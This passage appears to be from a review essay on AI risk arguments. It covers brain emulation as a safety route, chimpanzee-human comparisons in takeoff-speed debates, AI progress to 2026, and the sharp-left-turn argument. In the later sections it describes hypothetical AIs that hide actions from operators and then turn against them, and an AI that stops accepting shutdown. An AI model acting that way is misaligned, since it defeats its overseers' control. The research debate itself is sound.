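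Eth considers what Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) implies for safety. Hanson expects emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and perhaps also better at coordinating and preparing for disasters. Such workers should be better at building AGI safely. But employers would choose them for their profitability rather than their ethics, and fierce competition could lead firms to treat safeguards as a luxury. For this scenario to happen, emulations would also have to become cheaper than human workers, and the economy would have to adjust to them, before anyone develops another kind of AGI. This looks unlikely, since AI forecasts now give dates decades earlier than most forecasts for emulation.

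Bostrom's main worry is that, after the dangerous transition to emulations, the world would face another when somebody built artificial AGI. An emulation inherits the limits of the human brain, so AI designed from scratch would probably become more powerful in the end. If artificial AGI came first and went well, it could help manage the later arrival of emulations.

A simple calculation shows what the extra transition would cost. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if ordinary people build AGI directly, *e* the chance that the arrival of emulations causes one, and *b* the chance that AGI causes one later, when emulations build it. Emulation first is safer only if

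*e* + (1 − *e*)*b* < *a*

If *a* is 20 per cent and *e* is 5 per cent, for example, attempting emulation is worthwhile only if emulations reduce *b* to below about 16 per cent. That seems achievable for researchers who are faster and more careful than we are. But suppose half of all attempts produce neuromorphic AI instead, with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. Emulations would then have to reduce *b* to about 5 per cent in the other half to justify the attempt. The case for emulation is therefore very sensitive to the chance of spillover.

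Eth nevertheless favours emulation. The first emulations would be no smarter than the people they copied, so people would have a better chance of stopping a dangerous one than a rogue AI. Psychologists know something about recognising antisocial people, and copies of carefully chosen researchers could take over the harder work of designing safe AGI. To reduce spillover, Eth proposes developing nanoscale probes that record activity inside living neurons, because emulation probably needs them and neuromorphic AI might not. Sandberg and Bostrom did not consider such probes essential in their roadmap. If they were right, developing the probes would favour emulation less than Eth expects.

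*Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists beliefs that should make someone more favourable to emulation, including pessimism about people's ability to control AI, little concern about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and the belief that emulation and AI will arrive at about the same time. Someone can reasonably hold the first two today, but the last looks much less plausible than it did in 2014.

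### The dangers of emulations themselves

Salamon describes a world with emulations as unstable, because emulated researchers could build AGI faster than ordinary ones. A government could also copy loyal workers and keep resetting them before they changed their minds. Copies of a single person could cooperate closely enough to take over. Even if the first emulations shared ordinary human values, competition could favour versions that had fewer of those values.

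The timing of emulation also affects how disruptive it would be. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that it is probably safer for emulations to come sooner, because slower computers would make the change more gradual. They suggest less confidently that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, which would increase the number of different people among the first emulations.

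The risk also depends heavily on computer security. If computing power is easy to steal, a thief or hostile state could run copies of emulations on other people's machines, and the technology could upset the balance of power between countries. If owners can protect their computers, emulation is safer, and so is developing it openly. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research for this reason. Their advice conflicts with the fear of spillover, because AI companies could use openly published models of the brain. A project could publish its security methods while withholding its models of how neurons learn, but outsiders would have little chance to find mistakes in those models.

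Emulated people could also be harmed. The Foresight Institute lists privacy, failed uploads and the mistreatment of conscious emulations among the ethical problems. Someone who stole a copy of an emulated person could hold it captive on a private computer or make thousands of copies suffer. These harms would matter even if emulations did reduce the risk from AI.

### Emulations as trusted workers and models of human values

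Even if emulations arrived in time and their makers avoided the worst abuses, the emulations would still have to be affordable, accurate and trustworthy. Cost is a serious problem for the first generation. djbinder estimates that an hour of an emulated professional's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of the original person's. An AI company would pay this only for something that neither a living person nor an AI could provide.

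Fidelity is harder to judge. Eth argues that minor mistakes may be tolerable because brains cope well with small disturbances. djbinder warns that slightly wrong learning rules could act like a drug and leave the emulation "effectively drunk or insane". Both could be right, since people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. An emulation might likewise remain articulate despite errors that had changed its judgement, which would be a problem for a safety project because the emulation would seem more reliable than it was.

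djbinder also questions whether an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI system. Developers can inspect an AI's internal states, and they put far more effort into training and testing it. The advantage in inspection looks doubtful, since an emulation would also be a program with every variable open to view, and the microprocessor study shows how little such access can reveal. The concern about character is more convincing. Someone who has behaved well for 40 years has never had to live as thousands of copies, with the power to edit their own mind and the fate of humanity depending on their work.

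Some supporters hope to enhance an emulation gradually until it becomes a superintelligence that still has human values. This adds to the problem of trust, because a large increase in intelligence would change a brain much more than a drug does. At first the emulation could check each change and reverse those it disliked, but an altered mind might approve of changes that the original would have rejected. If only a few people received the enhancements, they would gain great power over everyone else.

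A more modest use of an emulation would be as a working model of human values. A review of Byrnes's *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* adds that an AI could examine the emulation to infer what people value. This would avoid the cost of running emulations as workers, and it could show how motives arise without relying on what people say about them. But one person's values would not represent everyone's, and scanning would destroy each person's brain. djbinder notes that language models already learn a great deal about human values from writing, and that researchers can interview living people. An emulation would add most where people can't explain their own motives, but it would probably come too late for the first decisions about AGI.

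### The case for emulation during a pause

These objections about timing would be much weaker if governments stopped AI development for long enough. Emulations would no longer have to compete with rapidly improving AI, and researchers could use the time to check that the emulations were accurate. djbinder regards this as the best case for investing in emulation and tries to estimate its value.

In djbinder's model, a pause has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, and emulation takes *T* months. Finishing Δ months earlier helps only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed in those last months. The probability of this is approximately

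*h*Δe<sup>−*hT*</sup>

Early research adds little to the chance that emulations arrive before the pause ends if the pause is very secure, because they would arrive in time anyway, or if it is very fragile, because it would collapse first. The gain is greatest when *h*, the rate at which the pause tends to collapse, equals 1/*T*, where *T* is the time emulation takes after AGI. The gain is then Δ/(e*T*), where Δ is the time saved by the early research. djbinder assumes that emulation takes 12 months after AGI and that $100 million spent beforehand saves 0.3 months, which gives a maximum of 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9 per cent. djbinder lowers this to 0.3 per cent because the pause is unlikely to have exactly the right stability.

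djbinder then guesses that there is a 1 per cent chance of a world in which emulations would be useful and countries agreed to a pause. In such a world, having emulations before the pause collapsed might reduce the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying 0.003 by 0.01 by 0.1 gives three in a million for the $100 million. djbinder thinks that $10 million might be worth spending but that $1 billion would be poor value.

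The 1 per cent chance of a useful pause is the weakest number in the calculation, and a chance ten times as high would make the benefit ten times as large. The estimate also depends on superintelligent AI being available to do most of the research. If governments stopped AI development before that point, human scientists would have to do the work, and the pause might have to last for decades. Early investment could then save years instead of days, but few political agreements are likely to hold for so long.

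A pause would make spillover more dangerous as well. A few ideas from neuroscience may hardly matter while AI companies are advancing quickly on their own, but if a pause had stopped other progress, a newly discovered brain algorithm could give someone what they needed to break the pause. Supporters of emulation during a pause assume that human brains have important abilities that AI still lacks, because otherwise emulations could not keep ahead of AI. But if that is true, any project that puts those abilities into a computer is also doing AGI research. Governments would have to restrict access to the brain models as strictly as they restricted AI, and could not assume that work was safe because it was called "emulation".

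### Emulation as a hedge against stalled AI

Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, considers the opposite situation, in which AI progress slows without anyone deciding to stop it. Koene, a neuroscientist at the Carboncopies foundation, builds on a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner expected effective computation to grow about 100,000-fold in four years through rapidly rising spending, more specialised chips and better algorithms. Some of these gains can happen only once. Computing clusters costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion would be close to the most that companies or countries could afford, and later growth would be much slower. If this expansion did not produce AGI by the early 2030s, AGI might be a long way off.

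Koene argues that progress would then depend on new ideas, many of which might have to come from studying the brain. Since this research takes years, he thinks anyone who wants to hedge against a slowdown should begin now. He favours whole-brain work over studies of single regions because intelligence may depend on how different algorithms work together. The hippocampus, for example, can store an event after one experience, while other regions learn more gradually. Detailed emulation might let researchers follow a single thought through the circuits that produce it and avoid some of the misleading correlations that Jonas and Kording found.

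AI has not slowed down since Koene wrote. Aschenbrenner's forecast implies that effective computation would grow about 18-fold per year, close to the 15-fold implied by Epoch AI's figures. The shift to models that reason at length did not require ideas from neuroscience. A slowdown is still possible, but AI systems are now much closer to AGI than they were in June 2024, so the hedge is less likely to be needed.

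Koene also treats spillover as a benefit. Emulation research works as a hedge if discoveries about the brain restart stalled AI progress, which is what opponents of the research most want to prevent. The argument will appeal to people who fear that AGI might never arrive, but those who would welcome a slowdown because it gives safety researchers more time have reason to oppose the research if they think it would work.

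## The comparison of chimpanzees and humans in arguments about takeoff speed

A common argument for a fast takeoff comes from our own ancestry. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor some six or seven million years ago. Our branch went on to develop language, science and nuclear weapons, while chimpanzees still fish for termites with sticks. In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. A human brain is only three to four times larger than a chimpanzee's and similar in design.
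2. Humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees.
3. Therefore a small increase in the resources behind an AI system could also bring a vast gain in power.

AI developers can supply an increase of that size quickly. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold per year, as in the 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, a threefold increase takes about ten months (log 3 / log 3.6 = 0.86 years) and a fourfold increase takes 13 months. If AI improved with extra resources as our ancestors' brains seem to have done, a change as great as the one from ape to human could happen in about a year.

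### Neuron counts across species

The figures for brain size are roughly right. According to *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a gorilla's 33 billion and a chimpanzee's 28 billion. The gap is smaller in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in perception, planning and language. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the human cortex has roughly twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, a difference of about 8 billion.

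Across mammals, the total number of neurons is a poor guide to ability. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as ours but has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. The team suggests that the extra neurons in the cerebellum may process signals from the trunk and from calls too low for people to hear. An animal can evidently gain many neurons for a specialised purpose without becoming more capable in general.

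Herculano-Houzel and colleagues argue that humans have a cognitive advantage because they have the most neurons in the cortex. Whales are the hardest case for this view. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that ten pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. This was almost twice the human figure, and they concluded that neuron numbers could not explain our cognitive advantage. They counted about 200 neurons per whale in small samples under a microscope, then scaled up to the whole neocortex.

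Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used a different method. They ground the tissue into a liquid containing loose cell nuclei, stirred it until the nuclei were evenly spread, and counted the nuclei in tiny samples. They found 3.2 billion neurons in a minke whale's cortex, a quarter of the 12.8 billion that an earlier microscope study reported for the species. They suspect that the microscope studies sampled too little tissue.

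| Species | Neurons in the whole brain (billions) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 16 |
| Gorilla | 33 | About 8 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 | About 8 |
| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 57 | 3.2 (earlier count: 12.8) |
| Pilot whale | No figure | 37.2 (prediction from related animals: about 3) |

The new count comes from half of one whale's brain, and the low figure for pilot whales is a prediction based on hoofed mammals. Researchers on both sides were also defending their own earlier work. Even so, humans probably do have the most cortical neurons. If the microscope method overstated the pilot whale's total as much as it did the minke whale's, the true figure would be about 9 billion, well below the human total.

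A twofold difference in the cortex still doesn't explain human power well. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the human cortex, which found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Within each study, individuals differed by 100 per cent or more. Some of that spread may be counting error, but if much of it is real, some people have twice as many cortical neurons as others. That is about the same ratio as between humans and chimpanzees, yet these people don't differ nearly as much in ability as humans and chimpanzees do.

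The claim that the two brains are similar in design has better support. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that human brains follow the same scaling rules as other primate brains and have the mass expected for their number of neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that humans have the same cortical layers, and that the proportions of cell types in them do not differ among great apes. Our ancestors may have acquired the extra neurons mainly by starting with more of the cells that produce neurons, which then kept producing them for longer before birth. That would support the argument, because it implies that a simple change produced human hardware. But two brains with the same layers and cell types could still differ in how their cells connect and learn.

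### What Yudkowsky infers from growing brains

Yudkowsky, who gave the fullest version of the argument in 2013, attributes most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans to better algorithms, not brain size. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, had been enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner.

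He draws the narrower conclusion that human evolution is evidence against the view that each further step in intelligence always takes exponentially more computing power. The path from *Australopithecus* to us needed better algorithms and a brain about four times as large, but not a hundred times as large.

The growth of our ancestors' brains is also evidence about how better software affects the value of hardware. A human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19 per cent, and extra thinking had little value, selection would have favoured a smaller brain, with the saved energy going elsewhere, such as to the immune system. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may buy so much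 more of it that they spend more in total. Yudkowsky infers that better software raises the return on hardware, and that more hardware can raise the return on better software. He admits that the fossils show the direction of this effect but almost nothing about its size.

The size is what a forecast of takeoff needs. Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Suppose that every improvement to an AI system lets it find further improvements worth *k* times as much. The total gain is then

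1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + *k*<sup>3</sup> + …

If *k* is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − *k*) times the original gain, which is twice the original at *k* = 0.5 and ten times at *k* = 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something stops it, such as a shortage of chips. Yudkowsky expects *k* to be well above 1 for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because it could rewrite its own algorithms.

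No human ancestor could do that. Natural selection improved their brains at a pace that didn't depend on how clever they were. Human evolution is therefore some evidence that the returns on better brains did not collapse on the way to our level, but it never included the feedback loop that *k* describes. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore can't show whether AI research gets harder faster than AI researchers get better.

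### How much of the human advantage is culture

A person who grew up alone in a forest could not build a bicycle. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for roughly 95 per cent of that time everyone lived by hunting and gathering. The people who later built factories and nuclear reactors had much the same brains as those hunter-gatherers. Neanderthals may even have had larger brains than we do, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that there has been no strong selection for bigger brains recently. Most of the growth in human power over the past 10,000 years must therefore have come from knowledge that people accumulated and passed on.

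A 2007 experiment also fits the idea that our main inborn advantage is a talent for learning from one another. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward, but the children did much better on social problems, such as copying a solution they had just watched. The experiment is weaker evidence about adults, because a toddler's brain has years of development ahead. The apes may also have been at a disadvantage in social tests run by humans.

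*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that most of what other animals learn dies with them. A species that starts to pass on its knowledge can therefore change very quickly. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes one way this could happen in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, drawing on work by Lewis and Laland. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill survives for an average of 1/(1 − *p*) generations, which is 10 generations at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. A gradual improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture abruptly more useful. The effect may be less abrupt in practice, because easy skills such as cracking nuts would start to accumulate long before hard ones such as building a boat.

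If culture explains most of the human advantage, AI developers can't repeat the gain just by tripling their computing power. Language models are trained on humanity's accumulated writing from the start, so they skip the long period when humans had capable brains but no writing to learn from.

Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He wrote that humans may have crossed a threshold when they began to share knowledge, one that can be crossed only once. He answered that we may be only slightly past it. People transfer skills slowly and badly, through speech and writing, whereas an AI could copy a complete skill into thousands of other systems. He then considered the reply that going from no sharing to a little may help much more than going from a little to a lot. But the printing press brought huge gains thousands of years after the invention of writing, which would be odd if the first step had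 delivered most of the benefit.

That is a good reason to expect AI systems to benefit from sharing what they learn. But it is a different argument from the one about chimpanzees, because it doesn't depend on the claim that a slightly better brain produced vastly more power.

### Christiano's reply

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) accepts that human power grew abruptly but denies that we should expect the same of AI. He argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that left more offspring in a forest, where inventing technology and accumulating culture were of little use. Since selection had not favoured these abilities, there may have been simple changes that would have improved them enormously. When our ancestors' circumstances changed, selection began to favour the abilities, and they improved fast.

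AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful. If a simple change would make an AI much more useful, somebody will probably find it early, while it still makes only a modest difference. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, and a slightly worse AI to have already changed the world before anyone builds an extremely powerful one.

He calls this a slow takeoff, though it would be slow only by comparison. His test is whether world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent per year. At 3 per cent, roughly the normal rate, doubling would take about 23 years.

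The reply persuasively weakens the human leap as evidence for a fast takeoff, because it explains the leap in a way that would not apply to AI. But it isn't evidence for a slow takeoff, since explaining why one change was abrupt doesn't show that the next will be gradual.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that the leap from chimpanzees to humans still provides weak evidence for sudden change, even if Christiano is right about selection. Evolution proceeds in small steps because offspring differ only slightly from their parents. If a series of small steps sharply raised intelligence, then some small changes to the design of a mind must produce large gains. A developer actively looking for such changes should be more likely to find them. A reader replied that intelligence may have changed little until evolution began to favour it, and then risen at an ordinary pace, without unusually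 large gains from small changes. The fossil record probably can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows when selection for intelligence began or how strong it was.

### Ngo's criticism

Ngo thinks Christiano's reply depends on two claims. One is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The other is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful. He gave the first claim a probability of 50 per cent and the second 30 per cent, but warned that these numbers were very rough. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 per cent.

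His doubt about the first claim comes from asking why no other animal has anything like human culture. He gives three possible explanations, with a probability for each. Culture may not be much use to a species until its memory and social skills are nearly human (40 per cent). It may be useful earlier without selection directly favouring it (45 per cent), because language takes at least two speakers and a listener has to trust what it hears. Or it may be too complex for other animals to acquire (15 per cent). Christiano's argument depends on the second explanation. The other two imply that some abilities suddenly become useful once the rest are in place, and this could happen in AI even if developers carefully aimed for usefulness.

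The second claim looks doubtful because researchers overlook things too. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks, which the field now depends on. Such an oversight can become more dangerous as computing power grows, because an idea that would have brought a modest gain on a small computer may bring a huge gain if it is first tried on a large one. Ngo adds that developers don't design a neural network's abilities directly. They train it on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over, so they may fail to select for what they want, much as evolution did.

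There is a good answer to part of this, because Christiano's point is about what the process selects for and would hold even if developers were no cleverer than evolution. Even a clumsy search for useful AI selects for each small gain in usefulness, whereas evolution did not select for small gains in culture among chimpanzees.

The history of AI since Ngo wrote partly supports both Ngo and Christiano. Developers had large language models for several years before they began training them to reason at length in 2024. The idea was simple and powerful, but developers adopted it late, as Ngo would predict. But progress sped up over the following two years rather than making a single leap, which is closer to what Christiano expected.

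Ngo's view shifted only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. He also thought both men's scenarios were so much faster than mainstream expectations that it would be more useful to compare them with mainstream expectations than with each other.

### Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this online. Yudkowsky conceded that progress should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim directly for general ability, but he thought Christiano had treated smooth progress as the default and then explained away the main counterexample. He argued that natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes. If relatively few genes turned an animal adapted to chimpanzee life into one that could eventually master metallurgy and nuclear physics, then a small addition to some designs can open up many new fields at once. Developers could come across such a design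 whatever they were aiming for.

He also argued that small differences in technology often lead to large differences in results, so a slightly worse AI would not necessarily have only a slightly smaller effect. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our "brain tech", yet they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI, but it broke the trend in Go.

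The examples show that this can happen, but not how often, and Yudkowsky picked them because they fit his argument. AlphaGo also supports Christiano in one respect. Few companies had invested heavily in Go before DeepMind did, so there was still a lot of progress that others had neglected to pursue. Far more people are now competing to make language models useful.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

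A related argument concerns the differences among people. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that people tend to imagine intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a line that also included mice, chimpanzees and possible superintelligences, the two would be almost at the same point, because they have the same brain structures, built from nearly the same genes. A steadily improving AI would therefore seem unimpressive for a long time, then pass through the whole human range quickly, leaving people little time to react.

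Human brain sizes give this some support. Yudkowsky notes in the 2013 paper that the mathematician John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size. Across people, the correlation between brain size and IQ is only about 0.3, and some of that may reflect things like childhood nutrition.

But the distance is small when measured in brain tissue and large when measured in scientific achievement, and we cannot infer from either measure how much extra work it takes to move an AI from one end to the other. It took a lot in chess, where programs could beat amateurs by the late 1960s but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. In mathematics, language models went from unreliable arithmetic in 2020 to research-level problems in 2026. That is fast, but developers increased training computation about 10,000-fold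 over those six years, while Einstein's brain was nowhere near 10,000 times the usual size.

AI also improves at different tasks at different rates. In 2020, GPT-3 wrote better prose than many adults do but failed at puzzles that most children can solve. Such a system has no single position on a scale from the village idiot to Einstein, so it can't pass one and then the other a moment later. It passes different people at different tasks in different years. Yudkowsky's claim has held up best as a warning that an AI with an average adult's skill at a task may be only a few years from an expert's. It has done badly so far as a prediction that AI would cross the entire human range at once.

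### AI progress from 2020 to 2026

A 10,000-fold increase in computation is more than eight successive triplings. If every tripling of resources brought a leap like the one from chimpanzee to human, AI would have made eight such leaps since 2020. Developers instead got a series of substantial improvements, which also required better algorithms. This is strong evidence against the simple argument at the start of this section, but much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who never thought that computing power alone explained the human leap and who said that no fixed amount of it would produce AGI.

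The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a more detailed picture. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, five more than the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points per year since September 2024, so the gain equalled about four months of ordinary progress. This was above the trend, but a leap like our ancestors' would have equalled many years of progress. About a week later, Epoch AI found that a new OpenAI model had roughly tied the record. No developer is therefore far ahead of the others in publicly released models. However, the leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, and if one company were pulling far ahead, the gap would probably appear in those first.

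METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The estimate also may not apply to vaguer tasks, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

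Both sides expected AI to help build better AI eventually, but they disagreed about how this would happen. In 2013 Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving system would either get stuck or break through into an intelligence explosion, with perhaps only a narrow band of slow, steady progress in between. Anthropic's models seem to be in that band, speeding up research without replacing the people who direct it. Both views allow for such a stage, but Yudkowsky's implies that it would be brief. It has not lasted long enough to tell who was right, because Yudkowsky also expected any system in the band to be moving towards the explosion.

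Past forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Experienced forecasters and the public were furthest off, but AI experts were also too cautious. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94 per cent by September.

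Steady progress can produce a forecasting error that large. If the problems in a benchmark are about equally hard, a steadily improving model will fail nearly all of them for years and then solve nearly all of them within a short time. Forecasters who misjudge the rate of progress even slightly will miss the rise completely. The errors are good evidence that progress has been fast and that people who predict the next few years from the past few tend to expect too little, but they don't show that progress has been discontinuous.

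One of these forecasts came out of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025 at less than 8 per cent, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as more than 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky was closer, but he had thought the result only about twice as likely as Christiano had, so it should shift our confidence in their wider views only a little.

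### What benchmark gains leave open

Steady gains on benchmarks make a takeoff through sudden, unforeseen jumps in AI ability less likely. If ability usually rose in such jumps, six years of frequent testing should have found several large ones across many tasks at once. Instead, the index has mostly risen by amounts that a forecaster could have extrapolated from earlier scores.

But benchmarks can miss the ability that turns out to matter. On Herrmann's physical puzzles, which were a kind of benchmark, chimpanzees roughly equalled small children. Someone who had only those scores would not have guessed that humans would be the species to reach the Moon. Scores on an AI benchmark built from well-specified tasks could likewise rise smoothly while some untested skill, such as choosing good research problems, went from useless to decisive.

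A gradual increase in ability can also produce an abrupt change in behaviour. In their 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators. It would have good reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it didn't. A slightly better version that could hide everything might act against them at once. The difference in skill is small, and a graph of test scores would not show the difference in behaviour.

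The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows that a smooth trend can be a poor guide to what comes next. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in stages, and each time the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. After one more pull of twelve inches, the number kept doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier stages would have expected another plateau. Fermi predicted the change because he understood uranium well enough to calculate it. AI researchers can plot past trends, but they have no comparable theory of how ability grows when AI does the research.

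Acceleration also doesn't prove that an explosion is coming. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, progress can slow after its speed doubles, and it would then settle down as it does when *k* is below 1. Acceleration could also be continuous and still be too fast to manage. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski. In Davidson's model, AI goes from 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and clearly superhuman systems follow within another year.

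World output, Christiano's own measure, can't yet tell us which view is right. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, about a thousandth of the world economy. If Christiano is right, growth should rise well above its normal rate while there is still time to respond. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep growth near normal until an AI is powerful enough to bypass them, so on his view normal growth is no reason to feel reassured.

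## Evolution as a model of AI training, and human power over other animals

A fast takeoff is most dangerous if the resulting AI has goals its developers did not intend. People who expect this often use two analogies. One compares AI training to evolution, which favoured genes that left more copies of themselves yet produced people who use contraception. The other compares our future position to that of gorillas, which are stronger than people but depend on human decisions for their survival.

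Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make both arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known recent case for expecting AI to cause human extinction. In their view, intelligence gave humans their power over other animals, and training will give a superintelligent AI goals that nobody chose. They think such an AI would have little use for people and would win a conflict with them.

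### Soares's sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that works well far outside the conditions of its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. It would not have to practise its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. At the same time, its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its developers intend, would fail. Soares calls this combination a "sharp left turn". An AI could cause one by redesigning itself, but self-improvement isn't essential, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains.

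Soares illustrates the idea with a fictional company that trains AI systems in video games. The systems learn to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to avoid strip-mining the Minecraft landscape. They also answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes far more capable. The habits of thought that kept it from making errors still work in its new circumstances, but it is no longer willing to let people shut it down, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off.

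Soares explains the difference by arguing that a system learns the same lessons about accurate thinking from very different tasks, much as a person learns the same arithmetic from sharing out apples or money. Training can also correct a mistaken belief, because it tends to cause a failed prediction or plan. But two systems with different goals can behave identically throughout training, and then nothing pushes the one with the wrong goal towards the right one.

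Human evolution is the main example. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it. They had no concept of a gene, so they could not have done either to spread their genes. Humans eventually understood genes, but most did not make spreading them their goal. They went on enjoying food and sex, and invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

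The prediction is hard to test in advance. An AI that answers moral questions well does not reassure Soares, because it could know what people want without wanting it too. He admits that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late, since most of the early evidence he expects is already in. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about the 2025 book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Soares says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds. AI has become much more capable since 2022 without such a sudden change, which counts mildly against the prediction. Observations of AI can't yet settle the matter, so a lot depends on whether evolution is a good guide to AI training.

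### Pope's reply

In a 2023 essay that won first prize in Open Philanthropy's Worldviews contest, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which saved some of the learning that other animals lose when they die. To estimate the size of that loss, Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives more than 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes to the genome.

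Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning reached the next generation, it would equal about 120,000 updates, so culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, human power grew abruptly because people began to pass on learning that had previously been lost with each generation, not because brains suddenly became much better.

AI developers have no comparable loss to remove. They spend most of their computation on a few large models, rather than training millions of small ones, deleting them all and passing on a slight adjustment to the next batch. Each new model usually starts from scratch, but it uses far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing all the earlier computation would add only about 11 per cent to the newest model's computation (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on).

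Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible, either because AI systems start doing AI research or because they gather their own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap, and developers can already study both in existing systems. He also compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capability and expected no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. If AI research by AI systems is like human research but faster, he sees no reason for alignment to fail suddenly.

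### Mowshowitz and Kulveit on the human leap

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thought that AI systems that improve the training of other AI systems are doing much the same thing humans did when they began to teach their children. Many copies of a human-level researcher, working in parallel at a computer's speed, could accelerate research by orders of magnitude. Even if they took over the work gradually, the change might take only a few years, whereas industrial civilisation took centuries.

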